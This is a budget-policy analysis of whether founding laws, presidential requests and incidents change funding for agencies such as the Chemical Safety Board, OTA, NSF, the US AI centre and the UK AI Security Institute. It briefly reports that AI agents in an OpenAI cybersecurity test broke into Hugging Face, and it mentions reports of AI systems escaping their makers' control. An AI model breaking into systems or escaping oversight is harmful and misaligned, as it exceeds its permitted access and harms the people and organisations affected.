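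The board also started far below its planned size. Its 1997 business plan called for 88 employees in 2000. In February 1999 it had 24 people, including four board members, and a budget of $6.5 million. It asked for $12.5 million for fiscal 2000 to grow to 60 people, but the president's budget included only $7.5 million. The senators who controlled its funding were already worried that its costs would grow too quickly.

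By the end of March 1999 the board had opened 11 full investigations and finished only two, and it had stopped taking new cases until October. A shortage of staff was part of the problem, but Wood also questioned how the board chose its cases, and found that only about a third of the $3 million in its largest contracts directly supported investigations. Other contracts paid for a website and a promotional video. A new AI institute could make the same mistake by spending its first budget on publicity before it has finished any tests.

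In January 2026, TribLive reported that the board had just over 40 staff, still fewer than the 60 it had hoped to have by the end of 2000. Its budget for fiscal 2026 is $14 million, having grown about 2.9% a year since 1999, not much faster than prices. The incremental view explains this period well. The law did not secure a large first budget for the board, and later budgets were built on that small base.

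### A base that survives requests for zero

In five budget requests up to fiscal 2026, the Trump White House asked Congress to eliminate the Chemical Safety Board, and Congress refused each time, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. For fiscal 2026, the House initially allocated $8.2 million and the Senate $14.4 million. The final amount was $14 million, slightly less than the $14.4 million in earlier budgets. Both chambers passed the spending package by large margins, but it funded many agencies, so the margins don't measure support for the board.

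The Chemical Safety Board's *Budget Request FY 2027* asks for $0 because the president again proposed to eliminate the board. The board's right to send Congress its own request was of little use, since the published document contains no other figure. An early House bill provided $8 million, according to a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats, but the full committee raised this to $14 million in June 2026. Until Congress passes a full-year law, a stopgap that expires on 11 December funds the board at roughly the 2026 rate.

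The board's case is not unusual. Its money comes from the bill that funds the Interior Department and about two dozen smaller "related agencies". The president requested nothing for four of these related agencies that had money in 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026) gives the figures:

| | 2026 law | 2027 request | House committee's 2027 bill |
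|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Safety Board | $14.0m | $0 | $14.0m |
| Institute of American Indian and Alaska Native Culture and Arts Development | $13.5m | $0 | $13.2m |
| Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars | $5.0m | $0 | $4.3m |
| National Capital Arts and Cultural Affairs | $5.0m | $0 | $4.0m |

The committee restored between 80% and 100% of each budget, so last year's figure was a far better forecast than the president's request. It cut the National Endowment for the Arts more deeply, approving $135 million when the agency had received $207 million in 2026 and the president had asked for $29 million. These are one committee's figures, and the final law may differ.

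### A law without an agency

Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) but never repealed the law that created it. Congress set up the office in 1972 to get its own advice on the likely effects of new technology, because most expert advice came from agencies that answered to the president. The act authorised up to $5 million for the first two years and "such sums as may be necessary" after that, with no end date. OTA's appropriations rose from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Its staff grew from 42 to a legal maximum of 143, and it also hired many contractors.

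The office had several features that should protect an agency. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, set its policies. The board appointed a director for a term of up to six years. By 1995 the office's budget base was more than 20 years old. A forecaster using the incremental rules would have predicted about $22 million for fiscal 1996. Congress instead provided $3.6 million to close the office, which had no money after February 1996.

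Congress closed the office during a broader effort to shrink the government. Critics argued that its work duplicated that of other organisations, and its reports generally took 18 months or longer, which was often too slow for legislators. Some of these complaints were old. In 1979 the chairman of the Senate subcommittee that funded the office said that colleagues' repeated questions made him doubt the need for it. The office survived another 16 years, so a hostile question from an appropriator can be a warning many years before closure. A more immediate sign came after the 1994 election, when the House did not formally appoint its members of the office's board.

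Congress never repealed the 1972 act, probably because it had no need to. Leaving the money out of a spending bill was enough to close the office. Since then, supporters have tried both to authorise new funding and to get an appropriation under the old law:

| Year | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Authorise $20m a year; 87 co-sponsors | No committee action |
| 2003 | Authorise $20m a year; 65 co-sponsors | No committee action |
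| 2007 | Authorise $25m a year | No committee action |
| 2011 and 2014 | Appropriate $2.5m | House rejected both |
| 2016 | Appropriate $2.5m | House rejected it, 179–223 |
| 2017 | Appropriate $2.5m | House rejected it |
| 2018 | Appropriate money for a restart | House rejected it |
| 2019 | Appropriate $6m for fiscal 2020 | House passed it; the final law left it out |

The old law made the later attempts easier because members could propose a short amendment to a spending bill without first passing a law to create an agency. But they still had to take the money from another budget, usually the accounts for the Capitol's buildings. They asked for less than an eighth of what the office received in 1995, and the 2016 attempt would have succeeded if 23 members had changed sides.

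Representative Mark Takano asked for $6 million again in testimony to the appropriations subcommittee (Takano (2024)), and 34 House Democrats requested the same amount for fiscal 2026. Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) reported that in late 2025 Takano's office said it intended to introduce another bill but gave no date. After 30 years, the law authorizing the agency was still in force, but the agency had no staff.

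Some of its work has continued elsewhere. From fiscal 2002, Congress told the Government Accountability Office to develop its own technology assessments, and the agency produced 16 by 2019. It then opened a dedicated unit with 49 analysts and planned to expand it to 140, after Congress asked for a more prominent unit in a report accompanying a spending law. This complicates forecasts based on statutes, because the unit grew in response to report language while the body with its own statute had no analysts. The Government Accountability Office already had a budget, a building and the trust of the committees, so Congress could add to it more easily than restart a closed office.

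### Large targets for science agencies

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 allows a test on a much larger scale, because the same law treated two kinds of spending differently. It directly appropriated about $52.7 billion, mostly to support American semiconductor manufacturing and research. For the science agencies, it mainly authorised increases that later Congresses would have to fund. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the research at American universities, had received about $8.8 billion in fiscal 2022. The act authorised $81 billion for it over the next five years, but appropriations soon fell far behind:

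| Fiscal year | Authorised | Appropriated | Share provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $11.9bn | $9.9bn | 83% |
| 2024 | $15.6bn | $9.1bn | 58% |
| 2025 | $16.7bn | $9.1bn | 54% |
| 2026 | $17.8bn | $8.8bn | 49% |

Over the four years, Congress provided $36.7 billion of the $62.1 billion it had authorised, a money ratio of 0.59 before adjusting for inflation. By 2026 the foundation was receiving slightly less than before the act, and considerably less after inflation. A forecast of $8.8 billion for every year would have been within about 10% each time, while a forecast based on the authorised amounts would have been 21% too high in the first year and more than 100% too high in the fourth.

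The act may still have made some difference. Appropriations rose by 12% in fiscal 2023, when the act was new and had supporters in both parties. The following year, Congress was bound by spending limits it had accepted in a 2023 deal to raise the federal debt limit, and the foundation lost most of the gain. It might have lost more without the act. But any help the act gave did not last, and the gap between the target and appropriations widened every year.

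The semiconductor money was more secure because the Commerce Department could award it without waiting for a yearly spending bill. A forecaster reading a future AI law should therefore check whether each large sum in it depends on such a bill.

### Money after the law expires

Congress gives OTA nothing even though its authorisation is still valid, yet it funds many programmes whose authorisations have expired. The CBO counted $461 billion in appropriations under expired authorisations for 2022. By 2024 the total had risen to $516 billion, under 491 authorisations. The largest example is medical care for veterans, which still receives more than $100 billion a year although its authorisation expired in 1998.

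Established programmes can therefore keep their money for decades after an authorisation runs out. Veterans' care has millions of patients and many defenders in Congress, and no appropriations committee would stop funding it because of a missed deadline. A small AI institute has neither advantage. The CBO figures also don't measure how likely a programme is to survive an expired authorisation, because they cover only programmes that still received money and leave out any that Congress stopped funding when the authorisation ran out.

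An expired funding authorisation is also less serious than a sunset clause, which ends the legal provision itself on a set date. When only the authorisation expires, the agency keeps its duties and powers, and Congress can keep funding them. After a sunset, the agency needs another legal basis for its work.

Even laws with well-organised supporters can be hard to renew when they expire. When a US law that protects companies from liability for sharing information about cyber threats was due to lapse, Congress used a stopgap to extend it only until 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported that banks, utilities and other industries wanted an extension to 2035. They hoped to attach the extension to the yearly defence policy bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

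### A law for the US centre

The US centre has neither a founding law nor a budget line of its own. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill that would give it a founding law, the AI Security and Innovation Act, introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Valerie Foushee (Office of Congresswoman Foushee, 2026). The bill would direct the centre to measure the risks of the most advanced AI systems, among other tasks. It would also require the centre to be established within 60 days of enactment (House Science Committee, 2026).

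The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in total, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The annual amount is twice the maximum that Congress set for the centre in 2026. But with 3% annual inflation, the $20 million for fiscal 2032 would buy only what $17.3 million buys in fiscal 2027.

Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" for the centre's many duties and proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the limit on how many specialist technical staff the centre could hire. The stated reason both times was that nobody yet knew the right number. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million, but warned against a change that could "undermine future progress on the bill". The members agreed that the centre should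 exist but postponed the debate over its funding and staffing.

The authorised amount matters even though it provides no money. House rules treat an appropriation above the authorised level as unauthorised, so a low figure can give opponents grounds to object to a larger budget. The risk is smaller while the centre's money stays in NIST's single research account, because the spending bill contains no separate amount for the centre. If the centre got its own budget line, as the Federation of American Scientists proposed, a $20 million authorisation could make it harder to appropriate more than that.

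The science foundation received between 49% and 83% of its authorised amounts. As a rough guide, the same shares of the bill's $20 million would give the centre between $9.8 million and $16.6 million a year. The lower figure is about the maximum for 2026, and the higher one would be a rise of two-thirds. Appropriators might be more generous to the centre, since $20 million is 1.6% of NIST's research account and would be easier to find than billions for the foundation. But given the foundation's record, the bill's passage alone would be little reason to forecast the full $20 million.

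A rival bill from Representative Ted Lieu, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would make a weaker commitment. It would create the centre only "subject to the availability of appropriations", so NIST would have no duty to open it if Congress provided no money. The bill would authorise $10 million for fiscal 2027 and no stated amount for later years, and the whole section would end six years after enactment. The bill also contains concessions of the kind Moe described. The centre could not require companies to share data, and no government agency could use the information they shared to regulate them.

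Lieu's bill would make follow-through easier to check. It would require NIST to send two congressional committees a summary of the centre's budget and goals every year, within 90 days of the president's budget.

### A research resource that has been here before

At the same meeting, the committee voted 29–0 for a bill to make the National AI Research Resource permanent. It gives academic researchers and students access to computing power, data and software that few universities could afford on their own. The NSF has led it as a pilot since 2024. Obernolte, who sponsored this bill too, argued that without it, advanced AI research might happen only inside large companies.

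Congress has come close to passing such a law before. An earlier version, the CREATE AI Act, cleared the Senate Commerce Committee in July 2024 and the House Science Committee that September. Axios (2024) described it as ready for a vote in both chambers, but it did not become law, and supporters had to start again in the next Congress. A unanimous committee vote in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence that the bill will pass than it appears.

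Unanimous votes were also normal that day. The committee approved the ten AI bills listed in House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, and Roll Call found only two members who voted against any of them. Committee members can easily support a bill that spends nothing. The votes show that neither party objects to the centre or the research resource, but not that either party would give up something else to pay for them.

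Neither bill appears to have had a vote in the full House by early December 2026. On 17 September, after autonomous agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, a bipartisan group of members was still urging House leaders to act on AI (Camden, 2026, *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*). Bills that have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

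Supporters could try to attach the bills to a larger one that Congress must pass, as the industries behind the cyber law are doing. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan have also drafted a broader framework that would put both bodies into law and override many state AI laws. Combining the measures could win support from companies that want a single national rule, but it would tie the two uncontroversial bodies to a much harder fight over states' powers.

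### What a founding law changes

A law authorising a government body helps its supporters argue for funding. They can tell appropriators that Congress has already approved the purpose, and in the House they can answer the objection that the spending is unauthorised. The law can also make the body harder for a new president to abolish, because a president can't repeal an act of Congress. But it does not oblige Congress to provide any particular amount, and a president who dislikes the body can still request no money for it or leave its senior posts empty.

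The Chemical Safety Board and OTA are well known partly because their histories are unusual, so using them as examples exaggerates how often founding laws fail. Most agencies created by law open without a seven-year wait. Lewis's estimates are a better guide to the odds because they draw on a much fuller list of agencies.

Even that list probably omits the earliest failures, which are bodies that Congress created but never funded. If the Chemical Safety Board had never received its $4 million, it might not have counted as a failure. Survival figures of this kind apply to agencies that have already opened, so they are more useful for the US centre than for a body that exists only in a bill.

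If Congress passes the centre's bill, a forecaster using Lewis's equation could raise the estimated chance that the centre lasts ten years by up to 14 percentage points, and by less if the law mostly reflects support the centre already had. The budget forecast should change much less until an appropriations committee includes a larger figure for the centre.

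## Do incidents and new governments move the money? The US institute from 2023 to 2026

Two events could have changed the US centre's budget. President Trump replaced President Biden in January 2025, and in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. The new administration changed the centre's name, duties and leaders, but Congress kept the same ceiling on its budget. The break-in had not brought the centre any extra money by early December 2026.

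### Three names and one ceiling

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in London on 1 November 2023, as the Bletchley Park summit opened. The institute had no appropriation, and the president had sent Congress his fiscal 2024 budget request eight months earlier. Late appropriations usually hurt new bodies, but in this case the delay helped the institute get money quickly. Congress did not finish the Commerce Department's fiscal 2024 funding until March 2024, so negotiators had time to add up to $10 million for the institute in the statement accompanying the bill.

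The Biden administration first tried to expand the institute by requesting about $50 million for fiscal 2025. The attempt failed because Congress never decided on the request. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* notes that Congress instead covered the whole year with a continuing resolution.

The new administration then shrank NIST. In early 2025 it dismissed some of the agency's probationary employees, who had only recently started their jobs, and encouraged others to resign. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left that February. According to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the number of posts in the agency's research account fell from 2,675 in fiscal 2025 to 2,450 in fiscal 2026, or by 8%. Posts for AI work rose from 81 to 93, so NIST seems to have protected AI from the general cut. The staff figures below cover all of NIST's AI work, of which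 the centre is only a part:

| Fiscal year | Amount for the centre | NIST's whole AI budget | Posts for AI work | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | No separate amount | $51.0m | 81 | 67 |
| 2026 | Up to $10m | $56.0m | 93 | 82 (planned) |
| 2027 (request) | $27m | $73.0m | 127 | 111 (planned) |

NIST also had trouble using the money it had. In fiscal 2025 it committed only $38.2 million of the $51.0 million available for AI, or 75%. It committed 97% of its money for quantum technology and 98% for biotechnology, although both had the same late budget and staff cuts. AI specialists are hard to recruit, which may explain the difference. NIST could keep the unspent money, and it planned to spend $70.0 million on AI in fiscal 2026, $14.0 million more than that year's appropriation. But the $12.8 million left over from 2025 was more than the centre's annual budget, so a sceptical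 appropriator could reasonably ask why NIST needed more.

The 2025 name, CAISI, dropped the word "safety". The current name, CAISSI, stands for Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump's preferred term for AI. The bill to put the centre into law would give it a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call.

The centre still tests AI models by agreement with their developers, focusing on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. It also has new duties that fit the new administration's priorities. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, these include assessing Chinese and other foreign systems and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

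None of this changed the ceiling. Congress allowed up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as for fiscal 2024. With 3% annual inflation, that would buy what $9.4 million bought two years earlier.

The centre has been through three yearly budgets and a change of government, so it passes the survival test of follow-through. The money ratio is harder to calculate because the 2023 announcement didn't state a budget. If we use Biden's request of about $50 million instead, the ratio is about 0.2.

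### Why sources give both $10 million and $11 million

News reports usually put the centre's budget at $10 million, while NIST puts it at $11 million. The $10 million is Congress's ceiling for fiscal 2026, although many accounts omit "up to". They sometimes also confuse this ceiling with the $55 million minimum that Congress set for all of NIST's AI research. MacKenzie, in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, describes the $55 million as a maximum.

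The higher figure is the "existing base" from which NIST calculated its request for fiscal 2027. NIST gives no reason for the extra $1 million. Inflation can't account for it, since NIST adjusted its AI budget by 1.7%, which would turn $10 million into $10.2 million. The most likely explanation is that NIST counts some of its other AI money as part of the centre's base.

There are also two figures for the request. The budget submission asks for $27 million, but Gates and Szakal showed an increase from $11 million to $28 million when they presented the budget in June 2026. The submission adds $16.053 million for the centre and $0.947 million for rising costs across all of NIST's AI work, which together equal exactly the $17 million increase that Gates and Szakal gave for the centre. They seem to have credited the centre with the increase in the whole AI budget, so $27 million is the better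 figure.

The size of the increase depends on which figures are compared. Going from $11 million to $27 million is a rise of 145%. Comparing Congress's $10 million with the $28 million in the presentation gives 180%, although the plan for the centre is the same.

### A request to more than double the budget

The $27 million request for the centre reached Congress in April 2026 and included the only programme increase in NIST's budget. The president wanted to cut the agency's laboratory budget from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Basic measurement research would lose $52.9 million, quantum technology $29.5 million and biotechnology $20.4 million. The proposed cuts to other laboratory programmes totalled $145 million, nine times the centre's increase.

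The increase could not have been predicted from the centre's own record. If NIST had followed the simplest incremental rule and asked for 110% of the base, it would have requested about $12 million. NIST tied the increase to the president's AI Action Plan and to growing demand for the centre's tests. The new administration had a reason to pay for the testing staff because it had found its own uses for the centre, such as studying Chinese models, though a forecaster might have expected it to lose interest in a body founded under Biden.

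About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign AI systems, and $5 million for research and published evaluations. NIST planned to hire 34 people, including specialists in AI evaluation and cyberattacks. It counted them as 25 full-time equivalents for the first year because they would start over several months. Their pay and benefits would cost $5.1 million, less than a third of the increase. Most of the rest would go to research contracts, equipment and other services.

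NIST also promised that, with the extra money, the centre would publish eight reports on advanced AI models in fiscal 2027 instead of four, and 12 a year from 2029 instead of five. Each additional report in the first year would cost about $4 million. Counting reports is a crude measure, since the centre also develops testing methods and works with other agencies, but it gives a congressional committee a simple way to check what it paid for.

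### What Congress has done with the request

The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026), reported on 15 May, would give NIST's research account $1 billion, including $274.6 million for local projects that members chose. The laboratories would get the remaining $725.4 million, slightly less than the president requested. Its NIST paragraph sets a total for the local projects but does not mention the centre. As in 2026, a figure for the centre would come in the accompanying report.

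NIST would have to fund the centre's increase by cutting other laboratory work more deeply. If the centre received $27 million of the House amount, the other laboratories would have $698.4 million, 16% less than in fiscal 2026. If it stayed at $11 million, they would lose 14%. The difference is small, but it would add to an already painful cut, and the directors of the other programmes would know that the centre had received the money.

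The Senate Appropriations Committee released its bill in November. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, gives a rounded $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole and lists AI among the fields the money would support, but does not mention the centre. The omission is weak evidence of indifference, because $27 million would be about 0.03% of an $81.1 billion bill, and a short summary has room only for much larger items.

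Neither bill had become law by early December. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reported on 19 November that funding levels were still unsettled. In the meantime, the stopgap does not entitle the centre to an increase.

Further delay would also reduce what an increase could achieve. If Congress waits until the end of February and NIST fills all 34 posts on 1 March, they will amount to only about 20 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2027, because seven months of the year will remain. The actual number would be lower, since NIST could not hire everyone on the first day.

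### A centre without a permanent director

The centre lost two directors while Congress was considering the request. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that a new director started in April and lost the job within days. The next director resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as the centre's acting director.

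An acting director can run tests and sign agreements, but is poorly placed to fight for the centre's budget. The head of NIST also has to defend the laboratories whose budgets would pay for an increase. Nobody has been in place at the centre long enough to build support the way the Atomic Energy Commission's division directors did.

The centre has also suddenly stopped publishing its research, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. There could be an innocent reason, such as too few staff after the departures, or a worry that the reports would help attackers. The centre may still be testing models and sharing the results privately. But NIST had justified the budget increase partly by the number of published reports, and a committee that sees none can't tell whether the centre is doing valuable work in secret or doing very little.

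More recently, officials at the centre were asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously. Critics fear that political staff will change or suppress findings to please the AI industry. This is a serious risk for a testing body, because its results are useful only if companies, Congress and other countries believe them. Others think that working closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

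The White House could both protect the centre in the next budget request and interfere with its reports. But the case that this arrangement will bring more money is weaker than it looks, because the president had already asked for $27 million before it was reported. The remaining obstacle is Congress, where members who want independent findings may become less willing to fund the centre. Closer presidential control may also shorten the centre's life. Lewis found that agencies under such control tended not to last as long, and the next president may not want a centre so closely tied to this one.

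The fiscal 2028 budget request, due in February 2027, will help show whether the optimists or the critics are right. If the request is larger and the centre resumes publishing, including results that embarrass American companies, the optimists will have been right. A larger request with no public reports would support the critics.

### Did the July break-in bring money?

The break-in is a useful test of the punctuated view because it drew wide attention to a problem that an existing government body was meant to study.

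The president requested the increase in April and the House committee reported its bill in May, so neither was a response to the break-in in July. If the final law provides $27 million, that won't be evidence that the break-in increased funding, though supporters may credit it, because Congress will only have granted what the president had already requested.

Congress could have acted faster by passing an emergency appropriation or making an exception for the centre in a stopgap funding bill, but there is no sign that it did either. On 8 November ABC News still reported the centre's budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

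In September, after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, President Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. The administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies. The president also established a Super Intelligence Force and asked a council of advisers to report on the risks. None of these steps required Congress to fund the centre, so they fit the symbolic view better than the punctuated one.

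A different incident that autumn shows how quickly a spending request can grow. On 12 November the White House budget director and the transportation secretary asked Congress for $30.1 billion to modernise air traffic control, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation. The next day, a nationwide order grounded aircraft. By 17 November the request had risen by two-thirds, to $50.1 billion, whereas the president's request for the centre had not publicly changed in the four months after the break-in. The administration may have planned the larger air traffic figure anyway, and Congress had not approved either sum.

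The comparison suggests some conditions that help attention lead to funding. Air traffic control had a detailed spending proposal before the disruption, and two senior officials were promoting it. Passengers stranded at airports could see what had gone wrong, and new equipment was an easily understood remedy. The Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, harmed few people directly. Doubling the centre's budget might not have prevented it, since the centre tests models by agreement and has no power over how companies run their own experiments.

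A defender of the punctuated view could reasonably answer that it is too early to judge, because friction delays a response. In June 2026, Gates and Szakal wrote that the Commerce Department and the White House had yet to review the fiscal 2028 request. The break-in therefore happened after NIST had started planning that request but before it had to be final. It is the first regular request that could reflect the break-in.

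This defence needs a time limit, because without one no outcome could count against it. The final fiscal 2027 law and the fiscal 2028 request would be a fair limit. If the centre gets no more than $28 million in either, we should conclude that the break-in did little for its budget. If it gets $60 million, that would be some evidence for the theory, though we would have to check whether later incidents or a new champion in Congress were responsible.

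Money could also have gone to defence and intelligence agencies, which have much larger budgets and may have expanded their own work on dangerous AI without saying so publicly. In that case, the incident would have increased spending on AI safety without helping the civilian body the government had created for it.

### Why the export-control bureau did better

The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, enforces limits on exports of sensitive technology, including advanced AI chips. The same bill funds the bureau and NIST, so the same subcommittees decide both budgets. The bureau is a useful comparison because its budget has moved very differently from NIST's, even though general explanations such as a tight budget or a late bill apply to both.

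| | NIST's laboratories | The centre | Export-control bureau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 law | $857.2m | No separate amount | $191m |
| 2026 law | $843.9m | Up to $10m | $235m |
| 2027, House committee | $725.4m | Not in the NIST paragraph | $450m |
| 2027, Senate committee | Within NIST's $1.1bn | Not in the summary | $414.2m |

For fiscal 2026 the president asked for $303 million for the bureau, $112 million more than in 2025, and the House committee agreed, according to Axios' *House GOP releases Commerce Justice Science bill* (2025). The final law gave it $235 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights*. MacKenzie calls this a 25% boost, but the increase over 2025 is 23% by Axios' figures.

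The bureau got only 39% of the increase that both the president and the House committee wanted. If the centre got the same share of the $16 million increase requested for it, its budget would rise to about $17 million. One case is weak evidence for a forecast, but it is a reason not to treat a president's request as the likely result.

The bureau's next budget increase may be far larger. The House bill would raise its budget by 91% from the 2026 level, and the Senate bill would raise it by 76%. The House bill's total would fall by $670 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, so the bureau's gain would come at other bodies' expense. The Senate committee's proposed increase of $179 million is more than six times the centre's entire requested budget.

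One difference is that the bureau has its own paragraph in the bill, while the centre does not. Members can see the bureau's budget, propose to change it and take credit for the result. The amount is law, so the Commerce Department can't quietly give the money to another programme.

The bureau's legal position is also stronger. Its paragraph cites the Export Control Reform Act, which gives it duties and powers that companies can't decline. Both committees would let it keep part of its money until spent, $180 million in the House bill and $94 million in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026). This makes it easier to sign long contracts, but it can't explain why the bureau did better, because NIST's research money has the same advantage.

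Leadership may matter more. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told lawmakers in 2025 that a bigger budget was a matter of national security in the global AI race. That gave lawmakers a named official to question and later hold to account. At the centre, the official who argued for more money in the spring could have left by the autumn.

The bureau can also point to a problem that more money would plausibly fix. MacKenzie cites reports that the bureau's underfunding had contributed to widespread smuggling of American chips into China. More investigators should catch more smugglers, and seizures are much easier to show than the centre's successes.

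A lack of lobbying does not seem to explain the gap. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the campaign group for which MacKenzie wrote, lobbied for higher budgets for both NIST and the bureau. In April 2026 it led a letter asking House appropriators to raise funding for NIST and the centre (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The 26 signatories included other campaign groups, two universities, AI companies and the business software firm Workday. OpenAI separately urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

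This is a broad group, but there is little sign that any of its members would give up much to win. The letter asked for an increase without naming a figure, and none of the largest AI developers signed it in its own name. Less than four weeks later, the House committee proposed cutting funding for NIST's laboratories by $119 million. The cut might have been deeper without the letter, and the committee may still have protected the centre.

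The centre's supporters in Congress have also found it easier to add work than money. The House Science Committee reports that, when it considered the bill to put the centre into law, members approved by voice vote an amendment requiring the centre to study AI systems that do AI research. At the same meeting, Representative Obernolte withdrew the amendments on the centre's funding and hiring. A body given more duties without more money can appear to be failing at its job.

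Competition with China may also explain the bureau's success. The House majority presented its bill as a way to counter Communist China, and export controls fit that description. But NIST also cited China in its case for the centre, which would test Chinese models and look for hidden weaknesses. A popular policy image may therefore be necessary for a large increase but not sufficient.

The bureau's size could also have helped it. Its 2026 budget was more than 20 times the centre's, so it had more staff to explain its needs, and it had a longer history with the subcommittees. But Cavalieri found that small budgets usually change by larger percentages than big ones. A 76% rise is therefore less expected in a $235 million budget than in an $11 million one, which makes the bureau's support look more important.

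The comparison could still change. The centre's 145% increase will be larger in percentage terms than the bureau's if Congress approves its full request. The bureau's 2027 figures are also committee proposals, and its final 2026 amount was well below what the House committee had wanted.

### How to read the final 2027 figure

Each of the four views has so far been right about part of the centre's history. The incremental view correctly predicted a flat ceiling from 2024 to 2026, through a change of government and two requests for large increases, one of which is still pending. It did not predict an administration's request for 145% more, and it fits the export-control bureau poorly.

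The political view seems to fit the case of the bureau, which is backed by a law and has a line in the budget and a permanent head. It was less accurate about the centre. It predicted that a small body with no founding law, inherited from a rival party, would be in serious danger in 2025, but the new administration kept the centre and then tried to expand it. The centre may have had more support than its legal position suggested. Or it may have survived because it was too cheap to be worth closing, in which case its survival is weak evidence about whether it will grow.

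If the symbolic view is right, we should expect public alarm to produce measures like the new names, the voluntary pact and the advisers' report. The request for 34 posts is harder to explain on that view, since few voters would hear about it. The punctuated view allows for large, sudden requests like this one, but there is not yet evidence from the break-in that attention changes funding.

If the centre's final amount for fiscal 2027 is $10–12 million, that would support both the incremental and symbolic views. The incremental explanation would be that Congress left a small item alone, and the symbolic one that politicians lost interest once they had responded in public. The bureau's final budget would help to decide between them. If Congress nearly doubles that budget in the same law, ordinary caution about large changes would be a poor explanation for freezing the centre's.

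A figure of about $17 million would resemble the bureau's result for 2026, with Congress accepting the president's direction but not the amount. At $27 million, presidential support would have mattered more than the missing law or the vacant director's post. Only a figure well above $28 million would suggest that an event after April, such as the break-in, had affected the funding, because it would exceed the administration's request.

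Before drawing any of these conclusions, a forecaster should check whether the final statement sets a floor or another ceiling. If it sets a ceiling, NIST's spending plan will be better evidence than the headline.

Congress could also fund the whole year with a continuing resolution, as it did in 2025. The centre's funding would then probably stay near $11 million, but that would be almost no evidence of how much support it has, because Congress would again have avoided the decision.

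## Do multi-year budgets hold? The UK institute and those of other countries

Congress has to decide on the US centre's funding every year, and it has often decided late. The UK institute has a spending plan that runs to March 2030. If a multi-year settlement protects a new body better than yearly appropriations, the institute's record should show it. So far its money has arrived on time, but the plan began with a cut, and ministers rewrote it after 16 months.

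### From a taskforce to a line in the budget

In April 2023 Britain's Conservative government announced £100 million in start-up funding for a taskforce on advanced AI models. That autumn it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute and promised to fund it at its 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade, provided that the institute showed it still needed the money and later spending reviews confirmed the funding. The government did not tie the £100 million to particular years, so we can't calculate a reliable money ratio for it.

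Labour won the July 2024 general election and kept the institute. That November the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government would make it an arm's-length body, which would have given its staff some independence from ministers. In June 2025 Civil Service World's *Spending Review* still described it as a directorate of the science department (DSIT). Ministers can merge or close a directorate without legislation.

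Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to Startups Magazine's *UK’s AI Security Institute to protect against AI risks to national security*, it would concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks, crime and weapons development, and work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. Its funding was not cut immediately after the name change. In April, DSIT (2025) gave the institute £66 million for 2025–26 and called this "continued investment", which supports the view that the zero DSIT later recorded for 2024–25 was only a bookkeeping matter.

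The institute passes the survival test because it has had money in at least three yearly budgets and a second government has kept it going. But a multi-year settlement doesn't explain its survival. In October 2024 the Treasury set DSIT's budget for 2025–26 only, and the four-year plan didn't take effect until April 2026. By then the institute had already survived the election and the change of name with only a conditional promise.

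### What £240 million meant

The spending review of June 2025 gave the institute £240 million over four years, part of £2 billion for the government's AI plan. That is £60 million a year, compared with an existing yearly budget of £66 million, so the total is £24 million less than four years at the existing rate.

In October 2025 DSIT (2025) published yearly budgets for the AI Security Institute and eight other research bodies and programmes. The institute was one of only two due to end the period with less cash than in 2025–26. The other was Britain's contribution to European Union programmes, where the department expected some temporary costs to wind down. The national research funder's budget would grow by 13% and that of the National Measurement System, which pays for work similar to NIST's, by 12%.

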